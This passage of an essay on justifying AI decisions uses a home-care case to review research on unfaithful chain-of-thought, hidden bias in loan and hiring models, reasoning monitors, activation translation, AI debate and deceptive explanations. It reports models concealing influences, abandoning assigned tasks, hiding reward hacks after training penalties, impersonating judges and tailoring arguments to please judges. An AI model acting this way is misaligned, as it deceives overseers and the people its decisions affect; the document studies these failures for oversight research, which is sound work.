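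An explanation can leave out a factor without giving a false reason, though. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. No explanation lists every influence, and a hint might lead a model to a real consideration, which it then reports. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as deception. But if the postcode only prompted the system to look harder at the woman's score, the letter would still be incomplete, though not false, and she would still want to know why clients elsewhere did not get the same scrutiny.

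Hints also test for only one kind of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three:

| How written reasoning can mislead | Test | Sign of a problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model settles on an answer and then constructs reasons for it | Add an influence | The answer changes, but the reasoning doesn't mention the influence |
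| The model needs to write something before answering, but the words don't reflect its computation | Alter or remove parts of the reasoning | Performance doesn't fall as expected |
| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the reasoning | Performance falls although the meaning is the same |

They found that no leading developer reports a full set of such tests.

### Hidden factors in loans and hiring

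*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the home-care case. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, made decisions on loans, job interviews and university places. A language model first read a few applications and suggested factors that might matter. For each factor, a program then produced two versions of many applications, one that emphasized the factor and one that removed it. A factor counted as hidden if it significantly changed the model's approval rate and the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30 percent of the pairs where the decision flipped. A statement that religion was "not a factor" still counted as citing it.

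Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and it cited religion in neither response. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it rejected the first application, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved the second. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision flipped.

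That last figure probably makes the model look worse than it was. The reported significance test implies that the decision flipped in roughly 350 pairs, about 220 times in favour of the minority religion and 130 times against. Many of those flips could be due to chance, in which case there was no influence to disclose. However, the difference of about 90 is too large to be chance, and religion was mentioned in only about 43 of the 350 pairs (12.4 percent). Even if all 43 were among those 90 cases, about half of the 90 would still lack any mention of religion.

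In hiring, the hidden effects favoured women and applicants with Black-sounding names, mostly by three to five percentage points. About a third of the effects across the three tasks have confidence intervals that include zero, so some may not be real.

Nobody could detect effects this small from one letter. The care service would have to rerun hundreds or perhaps thousands of files with only the postcode changed. A model's assurance that it is unbiased can't replace this test. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a model called Luna gave a Black male professor a trust score of 0.5 and wrote that it "does not adjust reliability based on the participant's race, gender, or profession". That could be true, but checking it would require comparing many of Luna's scores for people who differ only in race.

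A model's reasoning can also hide a change of task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that in 65 percent of Claude Sonnet's reasoning about sources it might object to, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from its assigned task. The reasoning looked responsible, and a reader would have to see the original instruction to notice that the task had changed. The woman might likewise need to see the system's instructions as well as its reasons.

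### When training penalizes the reasoning

Written reasoning is still worth reading. According to Naru News, OpenAI research from 2025 found that a monitor with access only to a model's actions caught 60 percent of one kind of cheating, while one that also had access to the model's reasoning caught 95 percent.

Newer models may make it harder to test whether stated reasons are the real ones. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring than earlier models' reasoning. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning, and has more control over what it writes. Google said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, but that its reasoning is legible and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less of it in its more powerful models. The companies use different tests, so their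 results aren't directly comparable.

Training can also remove evidence of a model's real reasons. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't feed into any production model. Hacking-related terms appeared 61 percent less often, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

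If total hacking rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model was therefore hacking more and mentioning a much smaller share of its hacks. In a comparable run where whatever applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change, although this compares only two runs.

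Similar accidents have happened at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such accidents could lead people to mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an honest error, and that later models could inherit the misleading style of reasoning. Similarly, if a care service penalized its system for mentioning postcodes, its letters would leave them out, but postcodes might still affect the hours.

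### Translating a model's internal activity

Another approach is to look inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a way to translate these into ordinary language. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction closely matches the original, on the theory that the description must then have captured what was in the activation.

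But a close match doesn't guarantee a true description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. Some descriptions mention details that never appeared in the text the model was reading. A reader can catch those errors by checking the text, but false claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to detect.

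Anthropic tested the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motivation. Auditors who had the translations identified the motivation only 12 to 15 percent of the time, but that was much better than the rate of less than 3 percent for auditors who had only other tools.

Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, as of December 2026, translating activations into text was proving tractable at Anthropic. The company already ran monitors based on such tools, but they weren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them was growing because models were doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

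In the home-care case, a translation might reveal that the system had inferred from the woman's postcode that she was poor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the method picks up a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it. But a model can represent a trait without using it. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that a user's race and gender affected models' internal estimates of the user's expertise but had little effect on what the models wrote, while socioeconomic status affected both. So even a reliable translation would only give a reason to run the experiment with altered postcodes, and couldn't replace it.

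### Does an adequate justification have to be faithful?

Suppose such an experiment shows that the system chose 12 hours because of the woman's postcode and then wrote A. Is A still an adequate justification?

Philosophers of science have long distinguished how someone arrives at a claim from how they defend it. In 1938, Hans Reichenbach called these the contexts of discovery and justification. A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream, but colleagues will still judge it by the experiments. Legal theorists make the same distinction between a judge's hunch and the written opinion.

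On this view, the postcode makes no difference to A. The objection about the ten-minute phone call (D) defeats A whether or not the system used the guideline, so the woman can win without knowing about the postcode. If a home visit then confirms her score and no exception applies, 12 hours is justified. It would be odd to give her 20 hours just because the software had reached 12 in the wrong way. Demanding complete faithfulness would also disqualify honest experts who rely on intuition.

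The opposing view is based on what the woman needs the reasons for, such as predicting the next decision. Suppose the guideline gives 20 hours to anyone who scores "needs help", but the system gives 12 hours in her postcode and 20 in the neighbouring one, whatever the score.

| Change to her file | Hours she would expect from A | Hours the system gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 | 12 |
| Her score becomes "needs help" | 20 | 12 |
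| She moves to the next postcode | 12 | 20 |
| Both | 20 | 20 |

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures this kind of failure by "simulatability gain". A second model predicts the first model's answers to altered questions, with and without the first model's explanation, and the gain is how much the explanation improves the second model's accuracy. Here, someone with no explanation might guess that the hours would never change, and would be right about one of the three altered files. Someone who relied on A would also be right about one, so A's gain is zero. Someone who knew about the postcode would be right about all three, a gain of two thirds.

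The paper concludes that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour, and Davies and Bearman note that it covered 18 frontier models. Stated reasons can therefore be informative even if they omit some influences. Faithfulness alone wouldn't be enough for prediction. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) points out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful explanation of its outputs, but nobody can predict anything by reading them.

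The woman also needs the real reasons to detect bias and mount a challenge that works. If the letter had cited her postcode, she would have asked whether the service gives less care to poorer areas. Because of A, she disputes the phone call instead, and winning that dispute won't change her hours.

A defender of the first view could reply that the service should then discard the system's output and apply the guideline itself. This is a good reply, and it also explains why faithfulness matters less for judges. In many legal systems, the published reasons of higher courts bind lower ones, so the next similar case should be decided the same way whatever the first judge's motives were. An AI system's letter has no such binding force, but if the service committed itself to A for every client and checked each result against it, it would correct the 12 hours as soon as her score changed, and the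 postcode would no longer affect the result.

However, this works only if the stated rule fixes the answer. Suppose the guideline lets the system depart from 12 hours when there is a risk of falls. The system could then write a respectable argument for 12 hours in one postcode and for 20 in the next, much as Claude did with the same debt ratio. Each letter might meet Govier's test of cogency and hold up against Walton's critical questions. Only comparing the letters would show that the postcode had determined which argument the system wrote. The more discretion a rule leaves, the less a good argument explains why the decision went one way rather than the other.

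Babic and colleagues are therefore right that faithfulness isn't part of what makes A a good argument. But the service is also telling the woman that A is why it cut her hours, and it is entitled to say so only if A had some influence on the decision. Showing that influence doesn't require a full account of the computation, which nobody can yet provide. A more modest requirement would be that the hours change when the reasons in the letter change, and don't change with a factor that the letter omits and that she could reasonably object to.

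The service can test both parts by altering files, without looking inside the system. (Whether the law entitles her to know the actual procedure is a separate question.) Testing the second part still requires somebody to think of the postcode. Arcuschin and colleagues' program can propose factors automatically after reading 30 applications, but its list can be incomplete, as can a list of critical questions.

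## Experiments on debate

Altering files can show whether a postcode affected the woman's hours, but somebody still has to judge whether the argument for 12 hours is good. Debate adds an opponent who looks for flaws in that argument. To test whether this helps, researchers mostly set questions with known answers and count how often judges choose correctly. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

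In early experiments, results depended largely on what the judge could see. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* notes that in 2022, short debates about long stories often failed to improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues hired about half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories that the judge couldn't read. Michael says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the debaters could show the judge verified quotations. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, where many of their errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that human judges reached 88 percent accuracy and AI judges 76 percent,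 against simple baselines of 60 and 48 percent. When judges could see everything the debaters saw, the results were mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this to suggest that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence and not from checking it better.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

People who judge a contested decision often already have an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 68 such judges, recruited from 650 candidates. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. They assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. The judges recorded an answer, questioned either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and answered again. Both debaters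 and consultants could cite reference sources. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges were right about 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy (p < 0.01). Among the sceptics, the advantage was only 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Before anyone argued, the sceptics' answers already happened to be 2.7 points more accurate in the debate sessions, which is more than half of that gap.

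For mainstream judges, much of debate's advantage over consultancy came from fewer switches from a right answer to a wrong one, which happened in 8.6 percent of debates and 22.9 percent of consultancies. Judges were overconfident after both, but their confidence matched their accuracy better after a debate.

### What consultancy leaves out

Consultancy does worse than debate because of how often the consultant argues for the wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues' breakdown implies that judges finished with the right answer in about 84 percent of sessions when the consultant argued for it, and in about 37 percent when the consultant argued against it. The figure for debate was 70 percent. If those rates stayed the same, a consultant who was right more than about 70 percent of the time would lead to more accurate verdicts than debate did.

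This doesn't make the experiment unfair, because researchers study debate partly out of concern that a very capable system might be wrong or dishonest in ways nobody can detect. In that case, a consultant's good record elsewhere is little evidence that its advice can be trusted. But a care service choosing a procedure for next year may have a system that is right about 90 percent of clients. The service needs to know whether debate would catch the errors in the other 10 percent without persuading the care manager to reject too many correct recommendations.

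Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) used a comparison closer to this in *Confirmation Bias*. They gave 192 people hard questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, along with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. People who talked to it were right 69 percent of the time, and those who also saw a short argument for each answer, 73 percent. So people would have done at least as well by copying the model's answer.

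In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers could check a GPT-4 model's answers online, and some also received research guidance from the same model. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues point out that these procedures were simple and that the results provide little evidence about longer debates. But the experiments do show that an oversight method needs to beat simply trusting the model, as well as a consultant who is wrong half the time.

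### A larger study with small groups

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants held a false belief that would tend to make them get more specific questions wrong, such as the belief that supersonic aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Each participant judged only one question.

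The researchers divided the participants among five conditions. The p-values in the table allow for the number of tests they ran.

| Condition | Correct before | Correct after | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate, judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
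| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

The main result is that accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Those percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. Because the group started below 50 percent, a debate that only confused everyone into guessing would also have raised accuracy, to about 50 percent. The final score is 7.6 points above that, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a group of 92.

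The two groups who went on to discuss the question also judged a debate first, so their results offer some reassurance. Across all three groups, roughly 320 people, the score rose from about 48 to 59 percent, which is hard to explain by guessing. This rough calculation suggests that debate does help people correct their beliefs, probably by around 10 points rather than 16.

Discussing the debate afterwards barely changed the human groups' accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. Combining separate verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues reanalysed the data as votes weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. A care service that wants several people to judge a debate might therefore do better to collect their verdicts separately than to hold a meeting.

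Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions. Participants in the last condition judged a debate on one question and then answered another on the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 49 to 67 percent and the p-value is 1.0, so they may have been guessing. The argument for transfer is that 58.4 percent is very close to the 57.6 percent in the ordinary debate condition. However, the confidence interval for the difference between the two extends roughly 14 points either way, so the experiment can't distinguish complete transfer from none.

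### When the judge is a weaker AI

People can't judge the millions of exchanges that training a model may require, so developers would like weaker AI systems to judge them. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which may be due to chance (p = .068), and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Most of the other models showed no significant change unless the researchers had first given them beliefs to hold. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and that the larger models probably already knew many of the relevant facts.

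Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges. Judges given the profiles and opinions of the human participants were up to 78.5 percent accurate after debates, compared with 70.1 percent for the people themselves. The two studies used different models, topics and ways of giving an AI judge beliefs, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that predicts when debate will help. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Their consultant defended its own solution, so it wasn't handicapped by an assigned wrong answer. In three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models they tested, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. It made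 no measurable difference in the other two.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the pairing of two gpt-oss models. Without a critic, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 percent, and in the rest it mostly summarized what the two sides had said. Such a judge might report that "the critic raises concerns about the phone assessment" without looking up how long the call lasted.

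Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. They found that nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and that letting the two sides reply to each other changed few verdicts. One independent critique may therefore be enough to check a finished letter, which could save a care service some money.

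### Training a model against a critic

Debate's inventors meant it for training, and most experiments have used models that never trained on the game. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train them, at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards.) The training repeated these steps on mathematics problems:

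1. Alice, the model in training, writes a solution.
2. Bob, the same model with different instructions, criticizes it.
3. A weaker model that never changes reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

The comparison condition had no Bob, and the judge read only Alice's solution. Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. They also trained a third model with an automatic answer checker instead of a judge, to estimate how well training could work.

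| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic answer checker | 77.3% |

The critic therefore raised peak accuracy by only about two points, though that is 45 percent of the gap to the answer checker. Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, so her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell from its peak. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or Bob. With Bob, the judge stayed about as good at recognizing correct answers for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak. This stability matters more than the gain in peak accuracy, because on tasks where nobody has the answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the right moment.

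These results depended on limiting how much Bob could write. In early runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced. Even then, Bob learned to raise trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems and, with the longer limits, to use bold text and emphatic language. Some of Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode them.

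Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title, compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney. They don't mind if Bob lies, because they discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. But they worry that the limit may prevent him from making substantive criticisms, so the judge misses subtle flaws. That seems a serious risk in a case like the woman's. Bob could mention the ten-minute phone call in one sentence, but he might need several pages to explain a mistake in the statistics behind the scoring formula.

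The judge also rewarded correct final answers regardless of the quality of the reasoning. If the judge could tell that the number of hours was right, a system trained this way would have no direct incentive to fix a bad argument for it. Debate training may improve stated justifications as well as answers, but this experiment measured only the answers.

### Disputes without a known answer

The COVID-19 claims in Rahman and colleagues' study were controversial, but a researcher could look up the answer to each one. Disputes over values have no such answer, so if the care manager judged a debate about how much risk of a fall is tolerable when another client could use the eight hours, no percentages like those above could be calculated.

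*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) raised this objection before anyone had run these experiments. Debate is most useful where there is no other source of truth, but then nobody can check whether it gave the right answer. The paper proposes starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge doesn't, and working up to questions about values. If honest arguments keep winning, that is evidence that debate will also work on questions whose answers nobody knows.

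The comparison with a scale is reasonable, but a kitchen scale that weighs flour accurately can't weigh a lorry. So the reply depends on whether judges who do well in one domain also do well in others. The 2019 paper lists this as an open question and says that without such generalization there would be little reason to trust judges on new questions.

The evidence so far isn't encouraging, even for questions with known answers. Debate helped when judges couldn't see the text and was less reliable when they could. On the same set of programming problems, it helped one pairing of models and made no difference to two others. Carro and colleagues' experiment tested whether a corrected belief about one question affects the answer to a neighbouring one, so even a clear positive result would not have shown that people who are good at judging debates about aircraft are also good at judging debates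 about fairness.

When debate works, it seems to do so by giving the judge something to check. In Elasky and colleagues' study, the critics offered evidence such as an input that makes a program fail. Michael and colleagues' debaters had verified quotations. D has the same role in the home-care case, because the care manager can look up the length of the call. The reply therefore seems sound for the factual parts of a contested decision. It may also cover some disputes about rules, where an opponent can produce a clause or an earlier ruling that the other side has ignored.

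Less can be checked in a dispute about values. An opponent could show that the service accepted a higher risk of falls for another client last month, and the care manager could confirm this. But that would show only that the service was inconsistent, not which decision was right. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic is better than the judge before relying on debate, but this test also needs known answers. There is no agreed sense in which a critic could be better at deciding how much risk is tolerable. Kenton and colleagues also expect an AI judge to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones when the question is subjective.

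### Debates about moral questions

At least one study has tested debate directly on contested questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on 145 moral and other subjective questions, with four models as debaters and a weaker one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. Since they couldn't measure accuracy, they looked at which side won and why.

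The judge tended to choose the same side of a question no matter which model argued for it. Its verdicts agreed 84.5 percent of the time in debates where both sides spoke at once, 85.9 percent where they took turns, and 77.7 percent in consultancies. If these figures are the share of verdicts on the more common side, coin tosses would score about 60 percent. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. That is plausible, but they didn't record what the judge thought beforehand. Some of the questions were also fairly easy, so one side may have had the better case, and a judge who consistently followed the better argument could produce the same figures as one who ignored the arguments.

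The debaters also adapted to their audience. The researchers first worked out which side each model favoured, then described a judge likely to disagree with it and asked the model to choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, and did so much less often without the description. This may do little harm if an opponent always argues the other side. But if the care service's system could choose which case to make, and had information that the care manager worried mainly about the budget, it might argue for 12 hours of care because of that worry.

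Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge as a stand-in for the truth on tasks that can't be checked automatically. This could work for questions that are merely hard, because the stronger judge will usually be nearer the answer. In the dispute over the eight hours, this method would measure whether the weaker judge agrees with the stronger one about acceptable risk. The woman might reject both judges' views, and a high rate of agreement between them would give her no reason to change her mind.

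### Checks that need no answer key

A more promising idea in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* is to use questions where people know part of the answer. The paper's example is a study in which researchers sent employers CVs that were identical except for the name, which sounded either white or African American. The names affected how many replies the CVs got. People may disagree about whether to hire a given applicant, but most would agree that the name shouldn't matter. Researchers could therefore test whether a few steps of debate make the name matter less, without having to decide who deserves the job.

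Similar checks apply to debate, where the verdict shouldn't depend on who speaks last or on style. But in Carro and colleagues' moral debates with turn-taking, the second speaker won significantly more often in five of the six pairings of models. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetoric shifted human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

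The care service could run checks like these without deciding how much risk is tolerable. It could repeat a debate with the speakers in the opposite order, or with only the woman's postcode changed, and give each version to different judges. If the verdicts differed between versions in enough cases, the service would have good reason not to rely on debate for these decisions. Consistent verdicts would rule out some kinds of unfairness, but the woman could still reasonably object to how the judges weighed her safety against the other client's needs.

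## Experiments on persuasive but flawed reasoning

The woman in the home-care case will probably never see a debate. She will get one letter from one system and will have to notice any flaws in its argument herself. Under Govier's cogency criteria, an argument can fail because a premise is unacceptable or irrelevant, or because the premises together don't sufficiently support the conclusion. Experiments suggest that readers sometimes notice irrelevant premises but often miss false ones. There is little experimental evidence on whether they notice insufficient support.

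### Wrong explanations for news headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system gave its verdict, and participants could revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation beginning "This is true because" or "This is false because". GPT-3 had written two explanations for each headline, an honest one for the right verdict and a deceptive one for the wrong verdict.

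The 11,780 observations went into a regression, which implies these average final ratings:

| Headline | Right verdict | Right verdict, explained | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict, explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

People still rated true headlines a little above false ones when they saw a wrong verdict without an explanation, but they rated the false ones higher when the wrong verdict came with an explanation. However, the verdict itself accounts for about 70 percent of the change in both rows.

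Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. Ratings of news headlines moved by an average of 0.39 points after an honest explanation and 0.68 after a deceptive one. (The paper's table and text describe these figures differently; this paragraph follows the table.) The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the difference may arise because people who already doubt a false headline have more room to change their rating when a deceptive explanation contradicts them than when an honest one agrees. The result therefore doesn't show that deceptive explanations are better arguments.

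### What "logically invalid" meant

The study also found that "logically invalid" explanations were less credible. This doesn't necessarily show that readers can spot bad logic, because logicians call an argument invalid if its premises could be true while its conclusion is false. Argument A is invalid in this sense, as are most arguments about what to do.

Danry and colleagues used a narrower definition, counting an explanation as invalid if the truth of the verdict did not depend on the truth of the explanation. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the project, describes such explanations as unrelated to the news title. Govier would call this a failure of relevance. The researchers had favoured explanations close in meaning to their headlines, so even the irrelevant ones probably stayed on topic. A comparable letter might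 defend the 12 hours by saying that the service reviews every client once a year.

This definition excludes defeasible arguments, because a valid explanation had to guarantee its verdict and an invalid one had no bearing on it. Neither category fits A, because an "independent" score supports the cut without guaranteeing that it is right. The study therefore can't show whether readers would notice that a ten-minute phone call is too little evidence.

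Irrelevance also made only a modest difference. When the AI called a false headline true, the average rating was about 2.58 with a relevant explanation and 2.35 with an irrelevant one. The study found no significant difference for true headlines or for a separate set of trivia statements. The 2.35 is close to the 2.39 average for a wrong verdict with no explanation, so readers seem to have ignored the irrelevant reason and still believed the verdict.

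Henselmans and colleagues found that current models rarely make this mistake, so readers will seldom encounter the defect they have some chance of noticing.

People who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were no less affected by deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew the topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading such an explanation, perhaps because they were overconfident.

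### Source labels and emotional language

How closely people examine an argument also depends on who seems to have written it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated the logical accuracy of comments, some of which contained fallacies. They marked fallacious comments down by 1.28 points when the comments were labeled as coming from an AI, by only 0.42 when they were labeled as coming from a human, and by 1.47 in the control condition. If readers treat letters the same way, the woman may examine A less critically when a care manager has signed it.

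Emotional language also makes fallacies harder to spot. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, had language models add emotional appeals to fallacious arguments while keeping their logical structure. This lowered people's detection scores, which count both missed fallacies and false alarms, by 14.5 percent on average. People also did worse when they felt fear or sadness than when they felt enjoyment. A letter about losing eight hours of care is likely to cause both fear and sadness.

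### Advisers who were always wrong

Someone who uses the same AI system repeatedly might learn how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments with the same basic procedure:

1. Participants answer 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two options, and say how confident they are.
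2. They discuss five of these questions with an adviser, who argues for an assigned answer.
3. In the first four conversations, the adviser is always right, right half the time, or always wrong.
4. In the fifth, the adviser always disagrees with the participant's answer.

The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. "Feedback" means participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

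| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 people) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 people) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser (140 people) | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, human adviser (123 people) | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

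Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 48 and 38 percent in Experiment 3 could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't mean that people prefer bad advisers. Persuasion was harder in that experiment because it ended with the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average. In Experiments 1 and 2, people were only a little over 20 percent confident on the last question.

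Feedback seems to have been a mixed remedy in Experiment 3, where every adviser argued for the wrong answer in the fifth conversation. When the adviser had been a bad one, 21 percent of people with feedback gave up a correct answer, compared with 48 percent without it. But when the adviser had been right every time until then, the share rose from 38 percent without feedback to 67 percent with it, even though these people had been almost sure of their answer.

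Jones and colleagues stress that trust mostly started high and fell when people saw errors. In Experiment 4, the AI adviser won 83 percent of first conversations in which it disagreed with the participant, so a perfect record could add little. A good record seems to have mattered more where people began almost certain of the right answer. This is worrying for a care service whose system is right about most clients, because a care manager who has watched it succeed for months may find it hard to question the system when it gets a file wrong.

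Participants noticed some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, an adviser who disagreed with them persuaded them 83 percent of the time if it was always right and 53 percent if it was always wrong. Yet by the fifth conversation, the two advisers were equally persuasive. Participants had rejected individual arguments without concluding that the adviser was unreliable. Even those who judged an adviser unreliable sometimes followed its advice. In Experiment 1, people rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61 percent still took its last piece of advice.

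Experiment 3 also included people who saw only a one-line hint stating the AI's answer. In the last round, the hint persuaded 17 percent of them to adopt the wrong answer, compared with 42 percent of those who talked with the AI, so being able to ask for reasons made people more likely to end up wrong.

### When the truth has an advantage

Debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. In these conversations, only the participant could refute the adviser, and arguing for the truth gave advisers little general advantage. In the final conversations of Experiment 1, advisers won 76 percent of the time when arguing for the truth and 82 percent when arguing for a falsehood, a difference that could be due to chance. In Experiment 4, AI advisers won 78 percent of the time when arguing for the truth and 63 percent when arguing for a falsehood, a suggestive but not statistically significant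 difference. Human advisers won 65 percent and 33 percent, respectively.

Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the advantage depended on how confident people were beforehand. It was about one percentage point for people who were 50 percent confident and 17 points for those who were 90 percent confident. That makes sense, because a person who knows little about a topic has nothing to compare an argument with. But people usually ask an AI about things they aren't sure of, and 45 percent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

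The woman knows whether she can get out of a chair, so she would probably resist a false claim about that in a letter. She is unlikely to have a firm view on the statistics behind the scoring formula, so a false claim about them might persuade her as easily as a true one.

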